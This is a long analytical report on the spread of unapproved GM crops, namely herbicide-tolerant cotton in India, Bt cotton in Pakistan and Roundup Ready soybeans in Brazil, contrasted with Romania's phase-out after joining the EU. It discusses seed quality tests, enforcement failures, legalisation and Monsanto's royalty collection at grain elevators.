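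Two seed associations that want the crop approved supported the study, and a big illegal market helps their case. The survey also left out Gujarat, where most of the illegal seed makers are based. The figures at the top of the range are inconsistent, because if 6.5 million acres is 24% of the cotton area, 7.2 million is about 27%. But the lower end fits a trade estimate of 15–25% that the US Department of Agriculture published in December 2025, according to Informist's *USDA foreign service cuts India 2025-26 cotton output view* (2025). A quarter of the cotton area is a reasonable working figure.

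### What is in the packet

Ambika Subash, an economics PhD student, surveyed more than 80 farming households in the Dhar district of Madhya Pradesh in May 2025 for Down To Earth. All of them knew that herbicide-tolerant cotton seed was probably illegal, and nearly half had bought it at least once in the previous five years. They heard about it from other farmers, company agents and WhatsApp groups. One company took 15 farmers on an expenses-paid trip to see its crop in Gujarat. Some seed came by mail order. In one village it arrived by bus, and middlemen took it to farmers' houses or handed it over at isolated spots, without a receipt.

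Brand names such as Glypho Guard 4G suggest what the seed is for, but the packets Subash saw did not mention genetic modification. One farmer said the distributor named on his packet might not exist.

Growers in Dhar paid Rs 1,500 to 2,100 for a packet of illegal herbicide-tolerant cotton seed, while popular legal brands cost Rs 900 to 1,000. They were paying extra for a trait that legal shops could not sell them, whereas illegal Bt seed in Gujarat had been cheaper than legal Bt seed.

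Farmers who buy the seed can check some of its traits. Spraying glyphosate on the crop soon shows whether it tolerates the weedkiller, and the harvest shows its yield. Several growers in Dhar who tried a brand called Killer found that it yielded less cotton by weight and went back to Bollgard II.

Jha (2026) reports in *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* that nearly 42% of the plant samples in the October 2026 study contained four added genes, including Vip3A, an insect-resistance gene that India has never approved. The cotton that Mahyco submitted does not contain Vip3A, so approving Mahyco's application would not make those plants legal, and the application's safety data do not cover them. Jha also reports that 98.2% of samples carried at least one GM trait and concludes that almost all of them were illegal, but legal Bt cotton would have tested positive too.

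A buyer whose crop fails has no legal claim, because the seed falls outside the laws on seed quality.

### Enforcement that belongs to somebody else

People who use unapproved GM seed can face five years in prison and a fine of Rs 100,000, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Ban on commercial release of GM crops will be against national interest*. But state and district committees are responsible for enforcement. When the approval committee receives a complaint, its staff forward it to the state's most senior civil servant, according to an official reply in the Parliament of India. In 2021, the approval committee's member secretary declined to comment to SciDev.Net on the illegal cotton because enforcement was the states' responsibility.

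States must also consent to legal field trials. According to Legacy IAS's *Status of Transgenic Crops in India*, Gujarat, Maharashtra and Telangana deferred a trial of another GM cotton that the national committee had approved. A state government can delay a legal trial just by withholding a letter, but removing illegal cotton would mean confronting its own farmers.

The national government's biotechnology department set up the inspection committee in 2018, according to SciDev.Net, but never published the committee's report. The 15% estimate reached the press anyway. Vijay Jawandhiya, a farmers' leader in Maharashtra who had written to several states asking for an investigation, said that no government wanted to know where the seed was produced.

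Police seize some of the seed. Down To Earth mentions a seizure of just over 700 packets in Maharashtra in June 2025, a tiny number compared with annual sales of 12.5 million. A year later, police in Telangana seized 12,800 counterfeit pouches and about 2,000 kg of suspected fake cotton seed, according to webindia123's *Telangana Police bust spurious cotton seed racket* (2026), though the report does not identify the seed as herbicide-tolerant. Raids on counterfeits, which cheat farmers, are presumably more popular than raids on seed that farmers want.

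Some growers have planted herbicide-tolerant cotton openly, daring the authorities to act. In June 2019, members of the Shetkari Sanghatana, the farmers' association that had defended growers of Navbharat 151, planted it on a member's farm at Akola in Maharashtra. Others then did the same in front of television cameras, and BQ Prime reported in 2022 that the protests had continued every year. The members called them a satyagraha, Gandhi's word for non-violent resistance.

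The national government had already been reluctant to make arrests because it feared angering farmers before an election, according to a 2018 Reuters report excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why isn't India's government arresting farmers using unapproved herbicide-tolerant GMO cotton seeds?* An unnamed official told Reuters, "If you don't allow them to plant legally, illegal planting will happen."

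### Weeds, pollen and wages

Opponents worry most about the weedkiller farmers will spray. Herbicide-tolerant cotton encourages farmers to use one weedkiller repeatedly, which kills the susceptible weeds and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Keshav Kranthi, a former director of India's central cotton institute, told SciDev.Net that the crop would increase glyphosate use, promote such "superweeds" and harm farmers' health. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classes glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Kranthi also expected the crop's pollen to reach ordinary cotton, since Indian farms are so small that growers could hardly keep the two apart. An expert committee appointed by the Supreme Court concluded in 2013 that herbicide-tolerant crops were unsuitable for India, according to PMF IAS.

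Glyphosate use in India rose 29%, from 27,721 kilolitres in 2024–25 to 35,642 the following year. Those figures include uses other than cotton, but the timing fits Kranthi's prediction.

Farmers reply that they cannot afford to weed by hand. Cotton needs weeding soon after sowing and twice more, when every other grower wants workers too. Maharashtra's black soil also turns sticky in the rain. The October 2026 study put hand weeding at Rs 12,000 to 15,000 an acre and glyphosate at Rs 750 to 850. Those figures may overstate the usual saving. A large grower told BQ Prime that he had spent Rs 15,000 in an unusually wet year, and the US Department of Agriculture puts the saving at Rs 7,000 to 8,000. Even the lower saving is several times the price of a packet of seed. The comparison leaves out the farm labourers, who would have earned much of that money.

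Most of the opponents' objections apply equally to an approved crop, and legalising it would probably increase glyphosate use further. But farmers already spray the herbicide, and refusing to decide has left the spraying unsupervised and no company responsible for slowing resistance.

### How much of this was delay?

Slow regulation cannot explain how the trade began, because the seed was in Gujarat by 2009, while the trials were still going on. It is also a poor explanation for 2016 to about 2021, when the regulator had no application to decide. Price policy explains that gap better, although the brinjal ban had already shown Mahyco that the committee's approval might not be enough to get a crop to market. An application has been pending again since 2022, by which time the illegal seed had reached nearly a fifth of the market. The regulator, the ministers and perhaps the court share responsibility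 for the lack of a decision.

The failure of legal seed also contributed. About 90% of the farmers in the Dhar survey said they had looked for new seed because pink bollworm and other pests kept attacking Bollgard II. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare has attributed a loss of 1.3 million bales in 2022–23 to insect attack on the approved Bt types. Mahyco's cotton uses the same Bt proteins as Bollgard II, so approving it would help with weeds but probably not with bollworms. Some growers would still have a reason to buy illegal seed with Vip3A.

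The length of the wait for approval only partly explains how far an unapproved crop spreads. Bt brinjal has been stalled since 2010, and in 2019 campaigners reported an unapproved crop of it in Haryana. According to GMWatch, they wanted the committee to confirm the find, destroy the plants and punish the suppliers, but spare farmers who had been duped. No one has found a brinjal trade close to the size of the cotton trade, though there may be more of it than anyone has noticed, because vegetable plots are small and easy to overlook. Herbicide-tolerant cotton also had an advantage from the start, because Gujarat already had breeders, seed growers and agents with years of practice in selling illegal cotton seed.

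## Bt cotton in Pakistan: what buyers got from an unregulated market

Farmers in Pakistan began planting Bt cotton in about 2002, eight years before the government approved any, and some of the first buyers did not get what they had paid for. In a field report that year, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn described 70 acres belonging to four growers in northern Sindh province. A ginning factory had sold the seed, which growers called "Australian cotton". In two of the four plots, about 60% of the plants were an ordinary variety. One grower had not sprayed against bollworms, believing that Bt cotton did not need it, and the worms damaged up to 30% of the bolls on the ordinary plants.

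In the same season, officials surveyed 1,000 acres of cotton in Sanghar, another Sindh district, after a campaign group complained about the seed, according to Dawn's *Failure of Bt cotton crop* (2004). The provincial government banned the crop, but farmers kept planting it.

Smugglers brought in seed from neighbouring countries, and Pakistani breeders crossed the plants with local varieties. Nearly all of the new varieties carried Cry1Ac, Monsanto's first-generation Bt gene, on which the company had no patent in Pakistan. *Economic Performance of Bt Cotton Varieties in Pakistan* (Nazli, Sarker and colleagues, 2010) reports that by 2007 nearly 40 unapproved varieties covered about 60% of the cotton area. Only 9% of farmers interviewed in 2013 said they had adopted Bt cotton by 2007, but many farmers did not know what they were growing. In the two districts that Nazli and colleagues surveyed,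 74% and 87% of growers planted it in 2008, so the 60% figure is probably closer to the truth.

Pakistan started work on GM cotton in 1997 but had no biosafety rules until 2005. In *Status of Bt Cotton Cultivation in Major Growing Areas of Pakistan*, Ali, Hameed and colleagues (2010) blame the delay on the time it took to set up new approval bodies. In *Information efficiency in a lemons market*, Ma, Spielman and colleagues (2014) add that the government hesitated to legalise the local varieties because Monsanto might sue. The National Biosafety Committee approved the first nine varieties in 2010.

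### The 2007 tests

Ali and colleagues ran the first laboratory tests of the illegal crop for the Pakistan Agricultural Research Council in the 2007–08 season. They took five samples at each of 126 locations, 42 in Sindh and 84 in Punjab, and tested two of the five. They used strips that show a line on contact with leaf extract containing the Bt protein.

The test strips showed no line at 16 of the 126 locations. The researchers then tested those samples for a marker protein that often accompanies the Bt gene. Seven of the 16 were genetically modified, presumably with too little toxin for the strip to detect.

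At the other 110 locations, the researchers rated the toxin level high if the line appeared within 5 minutes, medium if within 15 and low if within 30. Only 41% of the positive locations in Sindh and 36% in Punjab rated high. Nobody fed the leaves to insects, so these ratings don't show whether the other plants would have failed to kill bollworms. At 11 of the 34 positive locations in Sindh, only one of the two samples contained the protein, which suggests that dealers had mixed the seed or that breeders had not finished fixing the gene in the variety.

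Some variety names were more reliable than others. Bt-121, the most widely planted type in Punjab, had the protein at all 13 locations where the researchers sampled it, but IR-1524 had it at only three of five. Both were apparently among the nine varieties that the committee approved in 2010.

### What 593 farmers thought they were growing

*What are farmers really planting?* (Spielman, Zaidi and colleagues, 2017) compared farmers' beliefs about their cotton with the plants in their fields. The researchers divided the main cotton areas into six climatic zones, chose 52 villages in proportion to population, and picked 14 households at random in each village. The first tests, about 70 days after sowing, covered 593 of these 728 households. The rest had not planted cotton in 2013, had lost the crop to floods or had dropped out of the study.

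The team marked five random plants in each household's main plot and collected leaves and bolls. Strip tests showed whether the Bt protein was present, and a laboratory test called ELISA measured how much. A plot counted as Bt cotton if even one leaf tested positive. This rule was generous, because nearly a third of the Punjab plots had one positive leaf and one negative leaf.

11% of the farmers believed they were growing Bt cotton when the tests found none. Another 5% had Bt cotton but believed they did not, and 17% did not know, so 33% were wrong or unsure. In Sindh, 75% of the plots contained Bt cotton, but only 38% of the farmers thought they were growing it.

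The share of plants with enough toxin to kill a bollworm is less certain, partly because earlier studies put the lethal dose between 0.45 and 1.90 micrograms per gram of leaf (µg/g). The researchers therefore tried three thresholds. The percentages here come from their counts of plots.

| Threshold (µg/g) | Both leaves reached it | Only one leaf did | Neither leaf did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 62% | 38% | 1% |
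| 1.4 | 19% | 22% | 58% |
| 1.6 | 14% | 20% | 66% |

The paper's text says 10% of plots passed the strictest threshold, but its table shows 85 of 593, which is 14%. The results for the 0.6 level are also hard to believe, because only three plots fell below it on both leaves, yet the strip tests had found no Bt protein in 120 plots.

Spielman and colleagues urge caution about the toxin measurements because the two provinces handled samples differently. In Sindh, staff ran the strip tests in the field and measured the toxin in fresh leaves within 24 hours. In Punjab, staff froze the samples and stored them for 7 to 15 days, and some may have warmed up during power cuts. The average positive leaf contained 2.43 µg/g in Sindh and 0.98 µg/g in Punjab, which the researchers attribute to procedures and field conditions. Some Punjab plants may therefore have contained more toxin than the tests measured.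 The 33% figure is more reliable because it does not depend on the amount of toxin, and a second round of tests about 50 days later agreed with the first.

### A trait the buyer cannot see

A cotton seed with the Bt gene looks just like one without it. A healthy crop does not prove that the seed had the gene either, because bollworms are scarce in some years and other farmers' Bt cotton can reduce their numbers across a whole district. Herbicide-tolerant cotton is much easier to check, because a farmer can spray it with the herbicide and see whether it survives. Buyers of unofficial access to AI models can also struggle to tell which model they are using.

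Economists call this a lemons market, after the American slang for a bad used car. Buyers who cannot recognise good seed will not pay much extra for it, so careful breeders have trouble recovering their extra costs. Ma and colleagues tested this idea on the 2013 sample by comparing the price farmers had paid for seed with the amount of toxin in the leaves. An extra 1 µg/g of toxin, a large difference in these fields, was associated with a price only about Rs 20 per kilogram higher, or roughly 7%.

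Buyers had a few clues to quality. Seed from a supplier in the farmer's own village produced plants with about 0.28 µg/g more toxin, perhaps because it is harder to cheat a neighbour. Plants from labelled packets had about 17% more toxin than plants from unlabelled ones, and the labelled seed cost about 20% more. But in the analysis by Spielman and colleagues, farmers who bought sealed, labelled packets were not significantly more likely to be right about whether their seed was Bt cotton at all.

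Before 2010 the law made the problem worse, because the federal seed department could not register or certify a Bt variety until the biosafety committee had approved it. While the committee approved nothing, honest breeders had no official way to prove that their seed was good, and buyers had no official list to check.

The illegal seed was still worth buying for many farmers. Nazli and colleagues interviewed 208 growers in early 2009, half in Bahawalpur in Punjab and half in Mirpur Khas in Sindh. Bt seed cost Rs 181 a kilogram in Bahawalpur and Rs 195 in Mirpur Khas, against about Rs 110 for ordinary seed. Growers sprayed Bt cotton against bollworms 1.5 times a season in Bahawalpur and 1.2 times in Mirpur Khas, compared with 2.6 and 2.7 times for ordinary cotton, and Bt yields were higher in both districts. The farmers had chosen their own seed, so better farmers may have been more likely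 to choose Bt. Bollworms still attacked the crops of 36% of Bt growers.

Farmers who wrongly believed they were growing Bt cotton could also miss out on its health benefits. According to CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, Kouser, Spielman and Qaim (2019) found that farmers whose plants contained measurable Bt toxin spent less on illness caused by pesticides, while those who merely believed they were growing Bt cotton did not.

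### Weak plants and hardier bollworms

Weak seed can also harm farmers who never bought it, because plants with too little toxin let the hardier bollworms survive and breed. Only 6% of the households in the 2013 survey had heard of the advice to plant refuges, and none said they had followed it.

In *The level of Cry1Ac endotoxin and its efficacy against H. armigera*, Jamil, Shahzad and colleagues (2020) looked for resistance by feeding leaves from farmers' fields in Punjab to one of the main bollworm species. They estimated that it took 2.20 µg/g of toxin to kill 95% of the larvae, compared with 0.77 and then 1.59 in two earlier Pakistani experiments. The rise is a warning sign of resistance, but differences in method could also explain it, since the earlier researchers grew their plants under controlled conditions.

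Dubious seed was probably only part of the cause. In the same experiment, leaves from the top of the plant killed 79% of the larvae, those from the middle 48%, and those from the bottom only 3%. A larva that moved down the plant could therefore survive even on a variety with plenty of toxin in its upper leaves.

### After approval

The 2010 approvals legalised some of the varieties farmers were already growing, but most of the approvals lasted only three years, and the biosafety committee did not approve another batch until 2014. In the meantime, Punjab's seed council issued its own approvals for the province. The biosafety committee reviewed each variety separately, although almost all carried the same gene. Ma and colleagues argue that it could have approved the gene once and used the effort saved to check what shops were selling.

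By 2013, official approval indicated little about quality. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference in toxin levels between approved and unapproved varieties, and approved seed sold for about Rs 50 a kilogram less. They suggest, based on anecdotal evidence, that many of the best varieties were still circulating on the black market.

The problem had not gone away when Jamil and colleagues surveyed 400 farmers in 15 districts of Punjab. They tested 25 samples from each farm. Of the 9,682 samples that farmers described as Bt cotton, 10% did not contain the gene. They also measured toxin in 88 samples of Bt varieties from across the province, and 61 fell below the new lethal dose of 2.20 µg/g. Fewer would have failed by the older standards, so part of this result may reflect a tougher pest. But toxin levels also varied widely. The most toxic leaves of IUB-13, a popular approved variety,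 contained 3.42 µg/g in one district and 0.34 in another. Rainfall and fertiliser affect the toxin level, so a low reading does not always mean the seed was bad.

The approval process also set no minimum level of toxin, so a variety could pass the biosafety review and still do little against bollworms. Jamil and colleagues write that breeders concentrated on yield and usually sent a variety for toxin measurement only at the end.

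Approving a variety also did little to control what happened to its seed later. About half of the small farmers in the Punjab survey said they replanted their own seed for two or three years. In the 2013 data, plants from saved or bartered seed averaged about 0.8 µg/g of toxin, compared with 1.3 for plants from bought seed. Saving and mixing seed may explain the contrast with Gujarat, where illegal F1 seed performed as well as legal seed. Skilled growers there had to make the hybrids afresh from parent lines each year, while Pakistani farmers and dealers could save and mix seed of ordinary varieties.

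Unapproved seed has remained common. *In-depth analysis of Bt cotton adoption* (2024), another survey of 400 Punjab farmers, found unapproved varieties on about 22% of the cotton area. The share was 41% in one district and zero in two others. Among farmers with approved varieties, 83% thought Bt cotton controlled bollworms, compared with 77% of those with unapproved ones. The gap is small, but these figures are farmers' opinions about the technology, not tests of the plants.

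Newer traits have also begun to spread without approval. Pakistan had not approved cotton with two or three Bt genes when Jamil and colleagues published their results in 2020, but 53 of their 10,000 samples contained a second Bt gene and 224 contained a gene for glyphosate tolerance.

Pakistan's cotton harvest fell from 14.6 million bales in 2004–05 to 4.9 million in 2023. *In-depth analysis of Bt cotton adoption* lists substandard seed as one cause, alongside bad weather, resistant bollworms and insects that Bt cotton does not kill. *New policy to provide quality seeds* (Bhutta, June 2026) reported a policy to develop better varieties, particularly of cotton. In October the government planned to replace the seven-year approval process for imported cotton seed with a 12-month fast track, according to *Imported cotton seed to get 12-month approval* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

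A faster decision could bring in newer Bt genes before the black market supplies them, but it will not by itself stop dealers from mixing seed or make anyone compensate a farmer whose crop fails. Pakistani maize growers complained about the performance of hybrid seed in June 2026. Pakistan Today's *Seed complaints revive accountability debate* (2026) quotes the grievance that the farmer bears the loss when seed does not match the seller's claims. Cotton growers might have raised the same grievance twenty years earlier.

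## Herbicide-tolerant soybeans in Brazil, and the contrast with Romania

Brazil's biosafety commission approved a herbicide-tolerant soybean in September 1998, about three months after Monsanto applied. Court orders then kept the seed off the legal market for five years. Growers in the far south planted it anyway, using seed smuggled from Argentina.

The soybean, sold as Roundup Ready, survives the herbicide glyphosate. *Implication of Legal References on Technological Dissemination* (Lopes Rodrigues, Salgueiro Lage and Guimarães Vasconcellos, 2013) reports that the commission, CTNBio, found no evidence of risk to health or the environment but required five years of monitoring in the fields.

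### An approval that the courts suspended

The consumer group IDEC and the environmental group Greenpeace went to court, mainly objecting that the law required a formal environmental impact assessment and CTNBio had approved the soybean without one (Franke, Greco and colleagues, 2009, *The institutional and legal environment for GM soy in Brazil*). In June 1999 a federal judge banned planting and sale until the government had written safety and labelling rules, and asked Monsanto for an impact study (Borges, 2004, *GMO Timeline in Brazil*). Other accounts date the ban several months earlier or later, but no farmer had legally planted the crop before it.

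The case went to three appeal judges in Brasília and stayed there for years. One of them lifted the ban in August 2003, and the other two restored it on 8 September, about three weeks before the planting season.

As with India's GM mustard, experts had endorsed the crop but a court held it up. The government was also divided. The health and environment ministries resented CTNBio's power to overrule them, while the agriculture and science ministries supported the commission. The lawsuit was therefore partly about who had the power to approve a GM crop, and more safety data would not have settled that question.

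### Seed from across the border

Argentina had approved the same soybean in 1996, and by 2001 it made up about 90% of the country's soybean crop. Monsanto had no patent there. *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (Schnepf 2003), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that farmers ignored a law requiring certified seed and that the resulting black market kept prices low. Soybeans also breed true, unlike Gujarat's hybrid cotton, so a farmer who buys one sack can grow their own seed from then on.

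The state of Rio Grande do Sul borders Argentina. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn (2003), the head of a farmers' union in the state's Julio de Castilhos district said that local growers had heard about good yields in Argentina and gone there in about 1997 to get some seed to test. By the 2002–03 season, practically all of the district's 66,000 hectares of soybeans were GM.

Farmers told the Wall Street Journal that the new beans cut their herbicide costs by 20% (Stecklow and Moffett, 1999). Soybean prices were at a 25-year low, and growers across the border already had the cheaper method.

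In 1999 the state government estimated that 13% of its soybean land, or roughly 400,000 hectares, was planted with the GM crop. Industry sources told Down To Earth (1999) that smuggled seed would cover a million hectares, about a third of the total. By 2003 Schnepf put the share at 80%, and Massarani reported about 90% for SciDev.Net. These are all estimates of an illegal crop, but both 2003 figures indicate that it had spread to most of the state's soybean land within about six years.

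GM soybeans were less common in the rest of Brazil. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that 10–20% of the national crop was GM in 2003, and trade estimates went up to 30%. *Contracting under Weak Institutions* (Zylbersztajn and Machado Filho, 2006) says that GM soybeans offered smaller benefits in other states. Farmers in the north and centre were meanwhile growing more conventional soybeans, according to *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil*.

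Once planting was legal, the GM share of the national crop rose to about 66% in 2007. The ban had probably kept many farmers outside the south from using the seed, though it failed in Rio Grande do Sul. Some of the later growth would have happened anyway, since breeders needed time to put the gene into varieties suited to other regions.

### The crackdown of 1999

Unlike Gujarat's government, which tolerated illegal cotton, the government of Rio Grande do Sul tried hard to get rid of GM soybeans. The left-wing Workers' Party had narrowly won the governorship in late 1998. The state's agriculture secretary, José Hermeto Hoffmann, heard from Greenpeace about European opposition to GM food and travelled to France and Britain to see for himself. He came back convinced that Brazilian growers would lose customers if they planted GM soybeans.

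Before the 1999 planting season the state put up posters, opened a telephone line for tip-offs and sent inspectors to farms with test kits that gave a result within minutes. Federal law allowed prison terms of one to three years for possessing the seed. The head of the inspection programme called conventional soybeans a "matter of national security", because GM seed would make Brazil dependent on a few large companies.

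In Julio de Castilhos, inspectors found GM seed on six of the first seven farms they checked, according to a local farmer. When the inspectors returned with federal police, about 100 growers followed them in pickup trucks until the inspectors gave up. In another town, farmers held inspectors for 30 hours, letting them out only to visit the chemist and the supermarket. Several towns passed measures declaring the crop legal.

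On 8 December the state assembly, controlled by a conservative party, voted 28 to 13 to leave the inspections to the federal government. Stecklow and Moffett write that federal officials had shown little interest in doing them. The governor promised a veto and offered $5 million in subsidies to farmers who exchanged their GM seed for conventional seed. Federal courts later ruled that states could not declare themselves GM-free.

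The state could hardly have enforced the law by checking farms, because growers tracked the inspectors' movements by mobile phone and could replace seized seed with a neighbour's. The subsidy was more promising because it offered growers something in return for compliance, but it came after they had seen the savings. Hoffmann also complained, fairly, that other states were not enforcing the law at all.

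### How the illegal crop became legal

Trade forced the federal government to act. China, the world's largest soybean importer, had decided in 2001 to accept GM soybeans only from countries that had approved them for export. In January 2003 it rejected Brazil's first application, partly because Brazil did not officially recognise that it grew any. The crop's illegal status was now hurting exporters, who also faced the risk that some European buyers would refuse it.

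The new president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, belonged to the same party as the governor who had ordered the inspections. In March 2003 his government issued a decree letting farmers sell the crop they had planted illegally. Osava (2003), in *ENVIRONMENT-BRAZIL*, reports that sales could continue until the end of January 2004, after which any remaining GM soybeans were to be destroyed. The decree did not address the next planting.

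A further decree in September allowed planting for the 2003–04 season while the appeal court was still blocking approval. Lula was abroad, so the vice-president, José Alencar, had to sign it. He hesitated for three days and acknowledged that it "contradicts Brazilian legislation", according to IPS. Agência Brasil's *Finally, vice president signs authorization for planting of genetically modified soybean crop* (2003) reports that the measure in practice limited planting to Rio Grande do Sul.

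Growers could plant only seed they had saved from their own 2003 harvest, and only in the state where they had grown it. They could not sell it as seed, and they had to sign a document promising not to buy seed of untraced origin. Farmers who had obeyed the ban had no GM seed to save, so the decree gave a legal right to plant it only to people who had broken the law. Established seed companies could not sell GM seed either, which left smuggled stock as the only source.

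Another temporary measure covered the 2004–05 crop. In March 2005 Congress passed a Biosafety Law that permanently authorised registered GM soybeans and settled the dispute over who could approve a GM crop. The law made CTNBio's safety judgement final, though a council of ministers could still block a crop on wider grounds of national interest.

Farmers said they had been forced to choose between obeying the law and keeping up with their competitors in Argentina. "Nobody likes to break the law," the union head in Julio de Castilhos told Reuters after the September decree. IDEC's director called the March decree "very serious". Peasant groups such as the Landless Workers' Movement feared that legal GM crops would speed up large-scale farming and hand control of it to multinationals. The agriculture and environment ministers disagreed about legalisation, but both accepted that strict enforcement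 would mean burning the whole GM crop and imprisoning its growers. Franke and colleagues add that the government could also have faced large compensation claims.

Illegal planting changed the law mainly by making the ban more harmful to enforce. In 1998, enforcement would have deprived a few early growers of a harvest, but by 2003 it would have ruined growers across much of a state. This did not show that the missing impact assessment was unnecessary. The planting probably hastened legalisation rather than causing it by itself, since CTNBio had already approved the soybean and Lula's agriculture minister supported GM crops.

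### Collecting royalties at the grain elevator

Monsanto had lost control of the seed, so it charged for the harvest instead. In September 2003 it put notices in local newspapers warning that it would demand payment when farmers sold the crop, according to Agência Brasil's *Monsanto says it will charge royalties on transgenetic soybean crop* (2003). American growers had been pressing for a charge like this. They paid $9.30 to $15.50 an acre for the technology while Brazilians paid nothing, according to the American Soybean Association's *ASA Urges Adoption of Royalty System for Brazilian Exports Containing Pirated Soy*.

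Brazilian farm leaders were less willing. The head of the national farm lobby said that growers should not pay royalties on uncertified seed of unknown origin, and that some had bought seed sold as GM that turned out to be conventional. Monsanto's legal position was also unclear. Schnepf wrote in October 2003 that Brazil had issued no patent on the technology, but Zylbersztajn and Machado Filho treat Monsanto as the technology's legal owner.

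Monsanto could not negotiate with thousands of scattered farmers, but almost all of their soybeans passed through grain elevators (storage sites where farmers deliver the crop), processors and ports. Four trading companies, ADM, Bunge, Cargill and Dreyfus, controlled the route to export markets. Monsanto sent 250 warning letters, but the traders refused to cooperate. Monsanto then took action against a ship carrying Brazilian GM soybeans at the Italian port of Trieste, where it could threaten to enforce its rights under international rules. The traders agreed to negotiate, and the farmers' cooperatives followed.

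Under the resulting system, a farmer delivering soybeans could declare that they were GM, and the buyer would deduct a royalty from the payment. The royalty was R$20 a tonne, which Monsanto halved to R$10 in the first year. If the farmer did not declare them, the buyer ran a cheap test for the gene on each load. A farmer whose load tested positive was charged R$150 a tonne plus costs.

With that penalty and the full royalty of R$20, lying would have saved a farmer money on average only if the elevator tested fewer than about 13% of undeclared loads (20 divided by 150). Elevators were supposed to test all of them, so farmers had little reason to lie. About 98% of farmers signed up, and buyers found false declarations in 0.2% of cases. The system covered some 900 delivery points and collected R$41 million (about $14 million) on 4.1 million tonnes from the 2003–04 harvest.

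Later terms were more lenient. By 2007, farmers who had not paid for the technology when they bought seed owed 2% of the value of their grain, or 3% if they said it was not GM and a test showed that it was, according to *Private governance in royalty collection* (Mendez del Villar, Magri Ferreira and colleagues, 2007). Leaving aside the cost of the test, lying would pay unless buyers tested at least two-thirds of undeclared loads. Systematic testing had largely replaced the heavy penalty as the way to deter false declarations.

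Accounts differ on what grain buyers gained from collecting royalties. Mendez del Villar and colleagues say the buyers kept 15% of what they collected but were often reluctant to talk about it. CHEManager's *Brazil Soy Exporters to Police Monsanto Biotech Seeds* reports that merchants resented a decade of accepting legal liability without compensation. Even so, Reuters' *Royalty debate rages on in Brazil over GM crops* (2014) reports that by October 2014 some 500 companies had agreed to police payments for Monsanto's next soybean at more than 3,000 points.

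Zylbersztajn and Machado Filho surveyed 100 farmers and found that they too rejected the scheme, but growers had few other places to sell their harvest. The scheme worked because a few buyers handled most of the crop, the test was cheap and Monsanto could threaten the traders' ships abroad. It also depended on legalisation, since Monsanto had no enforceable claim to royalties while the crop was banned.

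A government could have enforced the ban at the same chokepoint, the grain elevators. Inspectors already had quick test kits in 1999, and testing lorries there would have been easier than visiting farms full of angry growers. By 2003, enforcing the ban this way would have meant turning away most of the state's soybeans, which no government was likely to do.

### Smuggled maize in 2005

Smuggling of other GM seed continued after Brazil legalised the soybean. In November 2005 a state legislator in Rio Grande do Sul, Sérgio Görgen, reported a small company for selling GM maize from Argentina. CTNBio had not approved any GM maize for planting. According to Massarani, tests on a sample bought from the company found that 27.5% of the seeds carried the glyphosate-tolerance gene of GA21, a Monsanto maize. Buyers who sprayed glyphosate, expecting the maize to tolerate it, would have killed most of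 the crop.

The head of the state's seed producers' association predicted that illegal maize would not spread as soybeans had, because most growers plant hybrids, which are hard to multiply. Osava (2005), in *BRAZIL*, also reports that the large farmers' federation said it would not tolerate another illegal seed and that the meat industry feared losing exports. But CTNBio had approved GA21 maize by October 2009, so any smugglers had at most a few years before they faced legal competition.

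### Romania: growers had to stop

Romania had allowed the same soybean from the start. Commercial planting began in about 1999, and by 2006 the GM crop covered 137,300 of the country's 199,200 hectares of soybeans, according to Pamfil and Badea's *Difficulties drafting the GMO legislation according to the EU acquis*. On 1 January 2007 Romania joined the European Union, which had not approved the soybean for planting, and growers had to stop planting it. Just Food reported that the government had not asked for a transition period.

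Romanian growers had strong reasons to keep planting GM soybeans illegally. They had grown them for years, and many had saved seed. Antofie and Sand-Sava (2022), in *Genetically Modified Crops in Romania before and after the Accession*, cite an estimate of about €500 million in losses for GM soybean producers. If demand and available seed were enough to defeat a ban, illegal planting should have become widespread in Romania, as it did in Rio Grande do Sul.

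The official record shows no GM soybeans in 2007. That doesn't rule out illegal planting, but the total soybean area also fell, to 140,000 hectares that year and 53,000 in 2008. If most growers had secretly kept planting GM soybeans and reported them as conventional, the total would have stayed high. Even if all the soybeans grown in 2008 had been illegal GM ones, the GM area would have fallen by more than 60% in two years.

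The figures for 2007 are less certain. They imply that Romania's conventional soybean area more than doubled in one season, from about 62,000 hectares in 2006. Growers may have found enough conventional seed, but some of the new crop counted as conventional could have come from saved GM seed.

The EU banned planting this soybean but allowed imports of GM soybeans for feed, so Romanian farmers stopped growing it and many users switched to legal imports. Romania's import bill for soybeans and soybean meal rose from $26 million in 2006 to about $210 million in 2008, and Pamfil and Badea say that most of the imports were GM.

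### What the Romanian controls could catch

Romania tightened its record-keeping for GM crops just before it joined the EU. *Romania Biotechnology Annual Report 2007* (Dobrescu, 2007) describes the rules. Growers needed a permit for each plot and had to buy certified seed. They had to report each sowing and harvest within seven working days, and tell the county every month who had bought the crop. Seed sellers had to keep a copy of each buyer's permit.

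These rules applied to lawful GM crops and were not enough on their own to expose a farmer who lied. But inspectors knew from the 2006 register where to look the following year. It listed 123 growers in Botoșani county alone, according to Duminicioiu, a campaigner for a Romanian farmers' group. Rio Grande do Sul, where growers had never registered an illegal crop, had no such list.

Dobrescu reports that farm support also favoured conventional soybeans, but growers still planted GM seed on about 70% of the soybean area in 2006. The subsidy therefore probably explains little of the change a year later.

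Romania's agriculture ministry carried out 1,883 inspections of conventional soybean and GM maize growers in 2007, and 1,083 in 2008. In 2007 it found 27 illegal growers on 408 hectares, about 0.3% of the 2006 GM area, according to *Scale of illegal GM cultivation in Romania lacks scrutiny* (Odobescu, 2013). The true area was probably larger, because a European Commission mission in April 2007 found that the control system worked but included too few official checks, according to *ROUMANIE* (Meunier, 2007).

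Greenpeace said in September 2007 that it had found illegal GM soybeans and maize on 110 hectares in Brăila county. Monsanto and the local environment commissioner replied that the soybeans were conventional. When activists came back to stop vehicles leaving the area, the crop was gone. Greenpeace then reported GM soybeans at a processing plant that did not keep GM and conventional grain apart, as Ciobanu (2007) recounts in *ROMANIA*. If that is right, at least one buyer was doing little to keep illegal grain out. However, GM imports were legal, so a positive test at a factory did not prove that the beans were grown in Romania.

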